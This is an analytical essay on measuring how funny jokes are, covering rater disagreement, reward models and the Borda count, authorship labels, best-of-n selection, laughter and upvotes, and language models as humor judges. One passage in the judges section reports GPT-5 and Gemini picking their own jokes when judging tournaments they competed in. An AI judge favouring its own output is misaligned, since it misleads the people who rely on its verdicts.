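The best program detected humor with an F1 score of 0.985. (F1 is 1 if a program finds every humorous text and never mislabels another text as humorous.) For the disagreement task, the organizers called a text controversial if the variance of its funniness ratings (the average squared distance from their mean) was above 1.79, the median variance in the training data. The best F1 on this task was 0.630.

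Even that overstates what the programs had learned. Five of the leading teams had identical scores, an F1 of 0.624 and an accuracy of 45.4%. If 45.4% of the texts were controversial, a program would get exactly these scores by labeling every text controversial. The winner's accuracy was 49.4%, lower than the 54.6% it would have achieved by labeling none of them controversial.

The label may be part of the problem. With at most 20 ratings per text, a different panel would have put many texts on the other side of the cutoff. The organizers also counted "I don't get it" as a 0, so the label mixes differences in taste with failure to understand the joke. If ten people give a joke a 4 and ten don't get it, the variance is 4 and the joke counts as controversial, although everyone who understood it gave it the same rating.

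These programs are now old. Newer work predicts the amount of disagreement instead of a yes-or-no label, but for other kinds of text. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) studied ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic language. Their predictions of variance correlated moderately with the real variance. Texts that split raters into opposing camps were the hardest to predict, and the models often underestimated the split.

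*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) explains that predicting the variance in people's labels is not enough. If 20% of people would label a text "yes" and a program predicts 80%, its variance is correct but it gets the majority label wrong. Such a program could predict how divided people would be over a joke, but not whether most of them would like it.

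### Recording who the raters are

Meaney (2020), in *Crossing the Line*, objected that humor competitions average everyone's ratings even though people's backgrounds influence what they find funny. Meaney proposed recording raters' demographics so that researchers could group the ratings sensibly, and adding an offensiveness label, which might help distinguish the humor of different generations. HaHackathon put both ideas into practice by recruiting equal numbers of raters from each age group and asking them about offense.

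Researchers who generate humor rarely report much about their raters. Loakman and colleagues reviewed 17 papers from 2018 to 2023 in which people evaluated computer-generated humor, irony or sarcasm. Only seven gave any demographic information about the raters. Four reported language proficiency, four reported location or nationality, and one reported education, but none reported age, gender or social class. One paper stated that all its raters lived in a particular country but did not name it. Only nine of the 17 mentioned how well the raters agreed. Loakman and colleagues recommend that papers include an "evaluation statement" covering recruitment, pay, training, agreement and the raters' backgrounds.

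The main counterargument is that demographics explain little of an individual's taste. Rosenbusch and Visser had 5,473 people in Germany, the UK and the US each rate ten jokes and humorous images. They also collected demographic details and measured personality, mood and moral attitudes. Each of these variables alone barely improved predictions of what a person would find funny. Accurate predictions required either the person's ratings of other jokes or very specific attitudes, such as, for a funny picture of a dog, whether the person liked pictures of cute animals.

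Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, reached a similar conclusion for judgments such as whether a comment is offensive or an email polite. They trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. Adding each rater's age, gender, race and education to the model's input improved its predictions slightly, and adding an arbitrary ID number for each rater improved them much more. Neither helped it predict ratings by people who were not in the training data. The demographic details had helped mainly with raters whose combination of attributes was unique, which let the model identify them individually.

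This is good evidence against using demographics to guess what one person will find funny, but weaker evidence against recording them. An average rating reflects only the panel's taste, so readers need to know who the raters were. Background may also matter a great deal for some jokes and hardly at all for most. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, finds that the effects of identity depend on the task and are less consistent when the subject is not socially charged.

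### *New Yorker* editors and the crowd

In the *New Yorker* contest, website visitors rate the captions and the editors then pick three finalists from them. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) treats the editors and the crowd as distinct audiences. So do Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a study of how well programs predict human preferences in seven fields. A project rule forbids treating crowd ratings of humor as ground truth, so they recorded the editors' choices and the crowd's ratings as separate labels.

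In an appendix, they compare the finalists from 227 contests with the 20 captions in each contest that the crowd rated highest among those the editors passed over. A simple program given only the wording could barely tell the two groups apart. It scored a random finalist above a random crowd favorite about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier version had reached 99.6%, but only because the magazine had tidied the finalists' punctuation.

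The editors' choices may still follow a pattern, since the program never saw the cartoons and looked only for simple patterns in the text. The result also doesn't measure how often the editors and the crowd disagree. The editors can pick only three captions, so they would have to pass over at least 17 of the crowd's top 20 even if they shared its taste. They also see the crowd's ratings before they choose, so the two judgments aren't independent.

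*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) compares an expert with the crowd more directly. An expert caption writer got perfect scores on two tasks built from the editors' finalists. But the expert agreed with the crowd only 60% of the time when choosing between captions the crowd had ranked near 10 and near 1,000, and only 40% of the time for ranks near 30 and 300. The paper suggests that experts look for originality and craft, while crowds prefer captions that are easy to get.

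Experts and crowds may have different tastes, but the expert's low scores are weak evidence of this. The test involved only one expert, and any one person's choices can differ from the average of many. The paper also reports that non-experts scored substantially lower on every task, so they matched the crowd's ranking even less often than the expert did.

Experts may agree with one another more than other people do. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* cites an experiment in which readers picked the better of two prose excerpts, and those with graduate training in writing agreed with one another considerably more than lay readers did. Training may have made them more careful or taught them a shared standard that other readers don't care about, and an agreement coefficient doesn't show which.

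A developer who wants to amuse as many visitors to the website as possible should use the crowd's ratings, because editors can't overrule the crowd on what visitors find funny. The editors are an authority on what belongs in the magazine, which may also depend on whether a caption is original or suits the magazine's style, so their choices are the better guide for a developer who wants captions the magazine would print.

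### One joke for everyone or different jokes for different people

Even after choosing an audience, evaluators still have to decide what to do when its members disagree. Suppose 40% of people rate joke A 5 and the rest rate it 1, while everyone rates joke B 3. A's average is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 and B's is 3.0, so a comedian who can tell only one joke and wants the highest average should tell B. A website that can show different jokes to different people should show A to the 40% who love it and B to everyone else, which raises the average to 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8.

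The website has to identify each person's group. If it does so correctly with probability q, the average is 1.8 + 2q, which is 3.4 at 80% accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, showing everyone B would give a higher average.

Pairwise comparisons record which joke each person prefers, but not by how much, so they leave out some of the information these calculations need. B wins a vote between the two jokes by 60 to 40. If everyone gave B only a 2, A would have the higher average, but B would still win the vote by the same margin.

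### Reward models and the Borda count

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons from many people without identifying who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They proved that when people's preferences differ, standard training ranks texts by Borda count, a score taken from a voting method. A text's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another text from the set.

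*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that training puts the texts' scores in the same order as their win rates. Training adjusts each text's score until the model's predicted win rate for it equals its actual win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents.

For example, suppose an audience compares a political joke, a pun and a weaker version of the same pun:

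| Joke | Rank among 60% of people | Rank among the other 40% | Average share of votes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political joke | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| Pun | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| Weaker pun | 3 | 2 | 20% |

The reward model scores the pun highest, although 60% of people prefer the political joke. Without the weaker pun, the political joke would win by 60 to 40. The ranking therefore depends on which other jokes are in the set, and language models often produce many versions of the same joke.

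Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the political joke's fans claimed to find the weaker pun funnier than the original, the original's share would fall to 40% and the political joke would come first.

Some developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then ranks texts by the number of pairs in which the majority chose them, which would put the political joke first in this example.

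Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors texts that most people find acceptable over texts that some love and others hate. If this carries over to comedy, a reward model trained on a mixed crowd will push a joke writer towards mild jokes, though neither paper tests this on humor. The proof also assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every text, while real reward models have to generalize from limited data. If raters disagree in the same pattern about every text, the Borda count generally ranks texts in the same order as the average rating. The rankings can differ when some jokes are much more divisive than others, and no method that uses only comparisons can recover the average in every case.

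### Reward models for divided audiences

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each text a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, the model learns a mean and a variance for each text, and in another it learns the probability of each of several fixed scores.

They tested it on chatbot answers that some raters had compared for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labeling which standard applied. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture. The drop revealed that the data combined two standards. The researchers then judged each answer by the low end of its range of scores. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, and the best cautious version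 did so 13.4% of the time. The cautious version was two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness.

Judging jokes by the low end of their ranges would favor B, which nobody hates, while judging by the high end would favor A, which some people love. But these ranges are hard to learn from comparisons alone. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that models that learn a mean and a variance need extra information, such as rough labels of individual answers as good, normal or bad. For jokes, the "both good" and "both bad" votes that Tikhonov and Ivanov discarded might provide this information.

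A range of scores shows that people disagree but not who likes what. For that, developers can train audience-specific reward models. One method, low-rank reward modeling, learns a few scoring functions that everyone shares and a set of weights for each person, as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) explains. Imagine that one function measures wordplay and the other satire, and that a pun scores 5 and 1 on them while a political joke scores 1 and 5. For someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the pun gets 4.2 and the political joke 1.8. For someone with the opposite weights, the scores are reversed. (In practice, the functions that a model learns may not correspond to anything with a name.)

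Recent work focuses on people who were not in the training data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single model can infer a new person's preferences from a few examples in its input. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) goes beyond scoring by adapting a system's behavior to a new user after a few questions. Rosenbusch and Visser's results suggest this approach would suit humor better than sorting people by age or gender, because a person's earlier ratings predicted their taste and demographics hardly did.

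Personalization doesn't help when everyone has to get the same joke, as in a magazine or a speech. A developer who knew everyone's preferences would still have to combine them, and averaging them requires knowing how strong they are. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates that strength from how quickly people choose, on the theory that strong preferences produce fast choices. With jokes, a slow choice might instead mean that the pun took a while to work out.

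Leaderboards have the same problem, since a single ranking cannot represent an audience split between several kinds of humor. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) proposes using the same pairwise votes to select a set of models that represents people with different preferences. A competition like MWAHAHA could then name one system that satire fans like best and another that pun fans like best, even if neither has the highest overall rating.

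## What ratings pick up besides the joke

Even raters from the right audience can give misleading scores. They may react to who is credited with a joke as well as to its words, and if the joke was chosen over fifty other drafts, its score is a poor measure of the writer's usual work. These problems matter most when researchers compare people with AI, because they often affect only one side's scores.

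### Knowing who wrote the joke

Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, cite an experiment in which people found the same written jokes funnier when the researchers attributed them to the comedian Chris Rock. An AI label might make jokes seem less funny.

*Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor* (Joshi, 2025) tested whether people rate jokes differently when they know an AI wrote them. The study recruited 193 people through Mechanical Turk and excluded 19 who answered too quickly, gave nearly uniform ratings or were statistical outliers. The remaining 174 each belonged to one of six groups and rated 25 jokes on a five-point scale. One group rated jokes by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet without knowing the source, and gave them an average of 3.34. Another group knew that an AI had written the jokes, and gave them an average of 2.93.

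Joshi overstates the evidence by reporting that chance would produce such a gap only about twice in a billion tries. The published averages and spreads imply that the test treated about 690 ratings per group as independent, although they came from only about 29 people. If differences between generous and strict raters account for more than about a third of the variation, the gap is no longer statistically significant.

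The gap also took time to appear. The first seven jokes had almost the same average rating without the label (2.99) as with it (2.91). The last seven averaged 3.48 without it and 2.97 with it. A simple prejudice against AI jokes should lower ratings from the start. The label may instead have stopped people from warming to the jokes, or the group without the label may have happened to include more people who warm up.

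Bower and Steyvers (2021), in *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, avoided this problem by showing each participant jokes under both labels. The 83 participants rated 60 human-written jokes from Reddit on a scale of 0 to 5, and each joke was labeled as human work for some participants and as AI work for others. The jokes averaged 2.83 with the human label and 2.77 with the AI label. The 95% interval for this difference extends only to about 0.13 points, less than a third of Joshi's gap. One weakness is that participants also rated 20 jokes actually written by GPT-2, an early language model. Those averaged only 1.42, so a decent joke with an AI label may have seemed impressive by comparison.

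*A funny companion* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) also found that 57 Mandarin speakers rated puns similarly whether they were told a chatbot or a person had written them. But in recordings of brain activity, the usual response to a word that doesn't fit its context was weaker when people thought the pun was a chatbot's. A label may therefore change how people process a joke without changing how they rate it.

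Results for other creative writing conflict too. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research that found a persistent bias against writing people believed was by AI. But *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of labels on how much people enjoyed short stories, although readers assumed that stories labeled as human-written had taken far longer to write.

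For jokes, the better-designed experiment suggests that the average effect is small. Researchers should still hide the source, since this takes little effort and they can't know in advance how a particular panel will react. The same applies when a language model is the judge. Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025) describes an experiment in which perceived authorship influenced the preferences of both 556 people and a panel of language models.

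Hiding a joke's source from raters can also be the wrong choice. Customers of a chatbot that tells jokes will know the jokes come from a chatbot, so ratings from people who also know this are a better guide to customers' reactions.

### Comparing one side's best with the other's average

Suppose a comedian and a program write equally funny jokes on average, with the same mix of good and bad ones. The comedian writes ten and publishes the best, while the program's first attempt goes straight to the raters. Each of the eleven jokes is equally likely to be the funniest, so the comedian wins 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time. If the program's developer picks its best of ten and the comedian gets one try, the program wins 91% of the time. In general,

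P(best of m beats best of n) = m / (m + n)

This assumes that whoever picks the jokes has the same taste as the raters. A worse picker gains less, and one who picks at random gains nothing. AI researchers use the term best-of-n selection for having a judge pick the best of a program's outputs.

Published human jokes have usually been through this kind of selection. Gorenz and Schwarz compared ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model now several generations old, with the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. They collected the 50 most recent headlines from its "Local" section, gave them all to ChatGPT as examples and asked for 20 new ones. They then drew 20 of the original 50 at random. Each of 217 students rated five headlines from each source from 0 to 6, without knowing which was which.

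The human headlines were drawn at random from those *The Onion* had printed, so its editors had already selected them from what its writers proposed. Gorenz and Schwarz don't report discarding any of ChatGPT's headlines. This difference favored *The Onion*, but the average ratings were close, at 2.49 for *The Onion* and 2.37 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT had an advantage too, because it saw the headlines it would compete against.

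It's quite possible that the professionals at *The Onion* had a small advantage over ChatGPT, although the study is sometimes taken to show that the two were equally funny. Of the students, 48.8% gave *The Onion* the higher average, 36.9% gave ChatGPT the higher average, and the rest gave both the same average. If students had no preference overall, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in fifteen.

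In another experiment, Gorenz and Schwarz compared ChatGPT with 105 Mechanical Turk workers who wrote jokes for the same prompts. Neither side had an editor, and ChatGPT's jokes were rated higher, 2.63 to 2.20. The workers earned $2.58 for answering nine prompts, so the result compares ChatGPT with ordinary people writing on request, not with skilled joke writers.

More recently, *AI Humor Generation* (Kim and Chilton, 2025) compared AI meme captions with human captions that had already received many upvotes, the same imbalance as in the comparison with *The Onion*. People liked the improved system's captions almost as much as the human ones. Since only the human captions had been selected for their popularity, the system may have been better than the result suggests.

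Random sampling measures typical quality only if it covers everything each side wrote, including what an editor rejected. To compare the best work, researchers can collect the same number of drafts from each side and have one person choose the best from both sets without knowing which side wrote which.

### Old jokes in new tests

A program can also get a good score by repeating somebody else's joke. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT in early 2023, using ten wordings of the request and starting a new conversation each time. Removing exact duplicates left 348 texts, and removing introductions such as "How about this one" left 128. Grouping different wordings of the same pun left the 25 jokes that made up over 90% of the total. The most common, about a scarecrow who wins an award for being "outstanding in his field",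 appeared 140 times.

All 25 jokes were already on the internet. About half of the remaining 99 texts were variations on them, and some of these no longer worked as jokes. For example, ChatGPT had one joke about a man who puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash, and another about a man who puts his watch in the blender to make time fly. It also mixed the two into a joke about a man who puts his money in the blender to make time fly.

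A rater who has never heard the scarecrow joke may find it very funny. That rating fairly measures the joke, but it doesn't show whether the program can write one. Raters rarely notice when a program didn't write the joke. In Bower and Steyvers's experiment, half of the human-written jokes carried an AI label, and 82% of participants did not spot the deception. Some of those who did had heard the jokes years earlier.

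Researchers can ask each rater whether a joke is familiar, as the JAPE team did. A panel is more likely than a single rater to include someone who knows an obscure joke. If 5% of people know it, the chance that at least one of 20 raters does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. People sometimes think they recognize a joke they haven't heard, so a "yes" is a reason to search for the joke, not proof of copying.

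Gorenz and Schwarz argue that Jentzsch and Kersting's vague requests invited stock answers. When they searched the internet for ChatGPT's *Onion*-style headlines, they found no evidence of copying. The 90% figure therefore describes what an early ChatGPT did when asked only for a joke, and it would be wrong to apply it to more specific requests, such as MWAHAHA's, or to current models.

Newer research measures originality in AI writing in general, without counting repeated jokes. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) checks how much of a text's wording appears in the model's training data and also scores the text's quality, because nonsense can be original. The wording check requires access to the training data, which most leading companies don't publish. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares meanings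 instead of exact words, so a paraphrase doesn't count as new.

Searching for long matching phrases and comparing meanings would both have trouble identifying repeated jokes. ChatGPT told one joke about a bicycle that fell over because it was "two-tired", and another about a bicycle that couldn't stand up by itself for the same reason. A phrase search could miss the connection because the wording differs. A comparison of meanings would probably find it, but might also match two unrelated jokes about bicycles. Two jokes are the same if they share a pun, and neither method looks for that specifically.

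### Measuring laughter in a comedy club

Some researchers avoid ratings and measure whether people laugh. In 2024, the comedy writer Joe Toplyn and the neuroscientist and stand-up comic Ori Amir tested Witscript, Toplyn's joke-writing program. Witscript and a longtime writer for a late-night talk show each produced jokes on eight news topics. The comedian Mike Perkins performed them at a club in North Hollywood, once for 35 people and once for 15. Each show had four human and four AI punchlines, and the second show used the other punchline for each topic. Perkins didn't know which jokes were which, and he told the audience that a friend had written them.

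Toplyn and Amir recorded the loudness of each laugh in decibels and added it up over time. In the larger show, the AI jokes averaged 106 decibel-seconds and the human jokes 104. In the smaller show, the AI jokes averaged 66 and the human jokes 99. The AI jokes scored higher on four of the eight topics and the human jokes on the other four, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

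With only 16 laughs, the experiment could have missed a large difference. Toplyn and Amir acknowledge this and require only that some AI jokes get more laughter than some of the human ones. But a program that usually lost to the writer would probably meet that standard too.

The selection of jokes also complicates the result. Undark's *AI Can Make You Laugh. But Can It Ever Be Truly Humorous?* reports that Toplyn, who sells access to Witscript for $5.99 a month, picked its entries from dozens of jokes. The human writer also submitted only his or her best work, but nobody reported how many drafts each side chose from. The test therefore compared a comedy writer with a program whose jokes a comedy writer had selected.

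The recordings also show how much a laugh depends on things other than who wrote the punchline. The two biggest laughs of the experiment came from the same topic, astronauts turning rocks into food, with 241 for the AI version and 236 for the human one. The other 14 laughs averaged 73. The topic may be funny in itself, Perkins may have delivered that setup especially well, or the audience may have been in a better mood by then, since the topic came seventh in both shows. Swapping the punchlines keeps these factors from systematically favoring either writer, but with only eight topics they still add a lot of noise.

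Perkins also influenced the measurement directly. Laughs lasted between 0.9 and 4.8 seconds and varied much less in loudness, so the total mainly reflected their length. He often began the next joke when he felt the laughter dying down, which ended the recording of that laugh.

People also laugh more when others do. Toplyn and Amir argue that this amplifies the reaction to every joke in the same way, but it can also amplify chance differences between audiences. If one person with a loud laugh happens to like a joke, others may join in, and the same joke could get a much weaker reaction the next night without that person. An audience of 35 therefore provides much less information than 35 people who rate a joke separately. Performing the same jokes for many audiences would show how much the reaction varies.

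Rating in private removes contagion but not the effect of order. In *ManzaiSet* (Kawamura, Nakai and Rekimoto, 2025), 241 people in Japan watched up to ten performances by professional comedy duos at home, in random order. The average rating rose from 78 out of 100 for the first performance to 83 for the tenth. Ratings also rose over time in all five of Joshi's groups that saw AI jokes, which Joshi attributed to people getting used to AI humor. The similar rise for human comedians in Japan suggests that people simply rate more generously as they go, whether or not the humor comes from AI. However, ratings fell slightly in Joshi's only group without AI jokes, so the question remains open. Giving each rater a different random order prevents these changes from favoring particular jokes.

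Whether laughter is a better measure than a rating depends on where people will encounter the joke. In stand-up comedy, the writer wants laughter in the room, and a rating from someone reading alone is a proxy for it. The audience for a caption or a chatbot's reply is someone reading alone, who is often amused without making a sound. Kawamura and colleagues also recorded their viewers through microphones, which could capture laughter that wasn't prompted by other people laughing, but the recordings can include speech, background noise and sound from the performance.

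### Upvotes and exposure

Votes on a website are easy to collect in large numbers, and researchers often use them to measure funniness. *Humor Detection* (2019), for example, collected jokes from Reddit and counted those with at least 200 upvotes as funny. By that rule, 2,025 were funny and 13,884 were not.

The number of upvotes a joke gets depends on how many people see it and how many of them like it. A joke that 100,000 people see and 1% upvote gets 1,000 upvotes, while a joke that 1,000 people see and 20% upvote gets 200. The second joke gets a fifth as many upvotes, even though its readers were 20 times as likely to upvote it.

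Reddit shows highly rated posts to more people, so early votes can attract further votes. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) measured this effect in an experiment on 93,019 new posts of all kinds. A program randomly gave each post an upvote, a downvote or no vote, then checked its score four days later. One extra upvote raised the final score by 11% on average, not counting the extra vote itself, and one downvote lowered it by 5%. A post with the extra upvote was also about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000.

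Because the votes were random, the quality of the posts cannot explain these differences. But the experiment doesn't show whether voters copied the people before them or whether more people saw the post. Either way, two equally funny jokes can get quite different scores if the first person to see one of them is in a bad mood.

Position on the page also matters. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the top 100 posts on Reddit's main feed of popular posts every two minutes for 11 months. Activity dropped sharply below rank 80. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because activity also raises a post's rank.

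Researchers who have only old votes can remove part of the distortion by comparing jokes posted under similar conditions. In their study of preferences, Spangher and colleagues looked for features outside the text that could predict its popularity, such as the time of day it was posted. Such corrections can't account for unrecorded influences, such as the first voter's mood.

Random exposure solves the problem directly. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses data from the website Upworthy, which randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. When the article and picture are the same, a difference in clicks within a test reflects the headline's wording. A humor website could do the same by showing new jokes in random order and hiding their scores until people have voted. Visitors would then see many bad jokes, a problem the *New Yorker* contest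 avoids with its bandit algorithm.

### Limits of blinding, matching and originality checks

Hiding a joke's author doesn't stop raters from guessing whether it was a person or AI. One of Joshi's participants thought that the AI's humor seemed "very structured, almost too perfect". If researchers asked raters to guess the source and then compared ratings by guess, the result would be hard to interpret. In Bower and Steyvers's first experiment, in which the jokes had no labels, people attributed 49% of the weaker human jokes to AI. They may have disliked those jokes because they suspected AI wrote them, or suspected AI because they disliked the jokes. Researchers can separate these explanations by assigning labels at random.

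Matching the selection process means deciding whether to give both sides the same number of drafts or the same amount of time. Ten drafts might take a comedian an afternoon and a program a few seconds. Giving both sides ten drafts measures who writes better jokes per attempt, but an editor who wants one good joke by the evening may care more about what each can produce in the time available. If the program writes 90 drafts while an equally talented comedian writes ten, the program's best joke will be the funnier one 90% of the time, provided that somebody can read all 90 and recognize the best.

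Originality checks can find only searchable text, so they miss jokes that circulate in bars or private messages. They also have to cover human jokes as well as AI ones, because people recycle jokes too. Of the 123 workers whom Gorenz and Schwarz asked to write new jokes, 18 admitted to copying from a website, social media or an AI tool. The check should come before anyone picks the best drafts. Otherwise, someone with good taste will tend to pick copied classics, and removing them afterwards leaves the human or AI set with fewer jokes or with its second choices.

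## Automatic humor scores and language models as judges

Collecting human judgments of jokes is slow and expensive, and a tournament between nine joke-writing models can require tens of thousands of comparisons. So for about twenty years, researchers have tried to automate the judging. Many of their programs scored well on tests, but the tests often measured something easier than predicting what an audience finds funny.

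### Humor classifiers

The first automatic judges were classifiers. Researchers trained a program on most of a collection of jokes and non-jokes, then tested it on the rest. Some results looked nearly perfect. ColBERT, a program by Issa Annamoradnejad and Gohar Zoghi, labeled about 98% of texts correctly in a collection that was half jokes and half news headlines.

A program can separate jokes from news headlines without detecting humor. Jokes often contain "I", "you" and a question mark, while headlines are full of names and have little punctuation. A program that learned only these patterns would do well on the test, but it would label a dull question as a joke and a satirical headline as news.

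The Dutch study that built its non-jokes from the words of real jokes showed how much the choice of non-jokes matters. Older neural networks did well when the non-jokes came from news or proverbs, but could not tell jokes from the generated non-jokes. Only RobBERT, a Dutch language model pretrained on large amounts of text, could tell them apart.

In 2019 Robert West and Eric Horvitz tightened the contrast further with an online game in which players "unfunned" satirical headlines, changing as few words as possible until other players took the result for real news. For example, replacing "spilling" with "drilling" makes "BP ready to resume oil spilling" serious. Both versions have the same style and topic and nearly the same words, so a program that relies on style would do no better than chance at picking the joke.

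In 2024 Zachary Horvitz and colleagues had language models edit headlines. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models could remove the humor from a satirical headline but had much more trouble adding humor to a serious one.

These classifiers are now mostly of historical interest. They detected whether a text was a joke, but developers of joke-writing systems usually need to know which of several jokes is funniest.

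### Asking a language model

A developer can use an LLM as a judge without a collection of labeled jokes, by prompting it to score a joke or pick the funnier of two. A program reads the score or choice from the model's reply.

In an early test, *Is GPT-4 Good Enough to Evaluate Jokes?*, Goes, Sawicki and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate puns in groups of five and compared the resulting rankings with rankings based on people's average ratings. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. When they told GPT-4 that it was a humor expert, its rankings showed no clear correlation with people's.

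GPT-4 helped write the best prompt. The researchers showed it 200 jokes with their human scores and asked what description of a judge would help match those scores. GPT-4 described a judge who liked puns and clever twists and disliked crude humor. With this description in the prompt, the correlation was between 0.16 and 0.31. Adding examples or explanations of what deserved a 1, a 3 or a 5 worsened the results, perhaps because people had rated only one of the jokes above 3.

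Numerical scores can also cluster so tightly that they barely distinguish one joke from another. *HumorRank* reports this problem with the language model Llama 3.3 70B, which scored about a dozen jokes for each of 1,000 or more headlines. When the model marked four qualities that were combined into a total out of 100, 88.5% of the jokes got exactly 70. On nearly a third of the headlines, every joke got the same total. A simple scale from 1 to 20 didn't help much, since 82.7% of the scores fell between 13 and 16.

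The researchers therefore switched to pairwise comparison. Their first prompt encouraged the model to reason at length, and the model called about 62% of the pairs ties. In the final prompt, they told the model to trust its first impression. For each pair, the model returned a short reason, a winner and a list of each joke's strengths or flaws. The researchers also varied which joke came first, because language models can favor a joke based on its position.

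A judge may also favor its own jokes. In a small trial with five headlines, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged a tournament in which they also competed, and each picked its own joke in 35 of 40 comparisons. *HumorRank* treats both results as self-preference and rejects both models as judges. The evidence is much stronger for Gemini. When Llama judged the full tournament on 300 headlines, Gemini's jokes won only 63% of their comparisons, while GPT-5's won 84%, so GPT-5 may have picked its own jokes because they were the best.

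### Funny answers to the wrong question

LLM judges fail most clearly on oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. One answer to the prompt "A taxi driver who has awakened" was "I can make this traffic jam 'disappear.' Should I?"

Sakabe and colleagues chose 200 prompts from oogiri websites and prepared eight answers to each. Three were human answers that had received the most, an average number and the fewest votes. Three came from language models trying to be funny, and one was a deliberately serious answer. The last was a popular answer to a completely different prompt. Four Japanese speakers rated every answer from 0 to 4 for overall funniness and five other qualities, and three language models then did the same with the same criteria. These are some of the average funniness scores:

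| Type of answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Popular answer to a different prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

People found the misplaced answers less funny than the serious ones. The models rated the misplaced answers almost as highly as real attempts, and Gemini rated them above the least popular human answers. Gemini also gave them 3.20 out of 4 for relevance to the prompt, while people gave them 0.94.

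Sakabe and colleagues suggest that the models tend to avoid low scores because developers train them to be agreeable. But the models did give low scores to the serious answers. They may instead have scored answers mostly on whether they looked like jokes, which the misplaced answers did because they had been popular jokes elsewhere. If so, the models were good at recognizing jokes but poor at rating them, much like the classifiers.

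Across all answers, the rank correlation between a model's funniness scores and people's was 0.27 for Claude, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini. Among only the most popular human answers, GPT-4.1's correlation was 0.03.

Some of this weakness comes from the human ratings, because an average of four ratings is noisy. If single ratings were as unreliable as those in HaHackathon, where alpha was 0.124, the average of four would have a reliability of 0.36. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the whole population's average rating of each answer would reach a correlation of only √0.36, or 0.60. Noise can't explain the high scores for misplaced answers, though, since those averages cover 200 answers and about 800 human ratings.

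### The best possible score

When people disagree, a judge's highest possible score depends on what it has to predict. Suppose 70% of the audience prefers one joke in each pair and 30% prefers the other. Two people chosen at random both pick the favorite with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both pick the other joke with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time.

A judge that always picks the audience's favorite will match a random person's vote only 70% of the time. No judge can do better unless it has information about the individual voter. But if the judge is scored against the majority's choice instead, it gets 100%.

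Most studies use the majority vote of a small panel as the target. If each of three panelists has a 70% chance of picking the audience's favorite joke, the majority picks it with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, so a judge that always picks the audience's favorite would match the panel 78% of the time. The table also shows how often a random audience member would match each target by choosing the joke they find funnier.

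| What the judge has to match | Perfect judge | Random audience member |
|---|---|---|
| One person's vote | 70% | 58% |
| Majority of 3 people | 78% | 61% |
| Majority of 7 people | 87% | 65% |
| Majority of the whole audience | 100% | 70% |

A score of 70% is therefore the best possible on the first test but no better than an ordinary person's on the last. The ceiling also depends on which pairs the researchers choose, because real audiences split more evenly over some pairs than others, and pairs with an obvious winner raise everyone's score.

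### Three annotators

*HumorGen* and *HumorRank*, by the same two researchers, used language models to judge tens of thousands of comparisons between joke-writing systems, then checked the models' judgments against those of three people.

In *HumorGen*, people and a language model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, compared the same 60 pairs of jokes. The model picked the same joke as the majority of people in 35 pairs, or 58.3%. *HumorGen* calls this well above chance, but tossing a coin for each pair would give at least 35 matches about one time in eight. The 95% interval for the agreement rate is roughly 46% to 70%.

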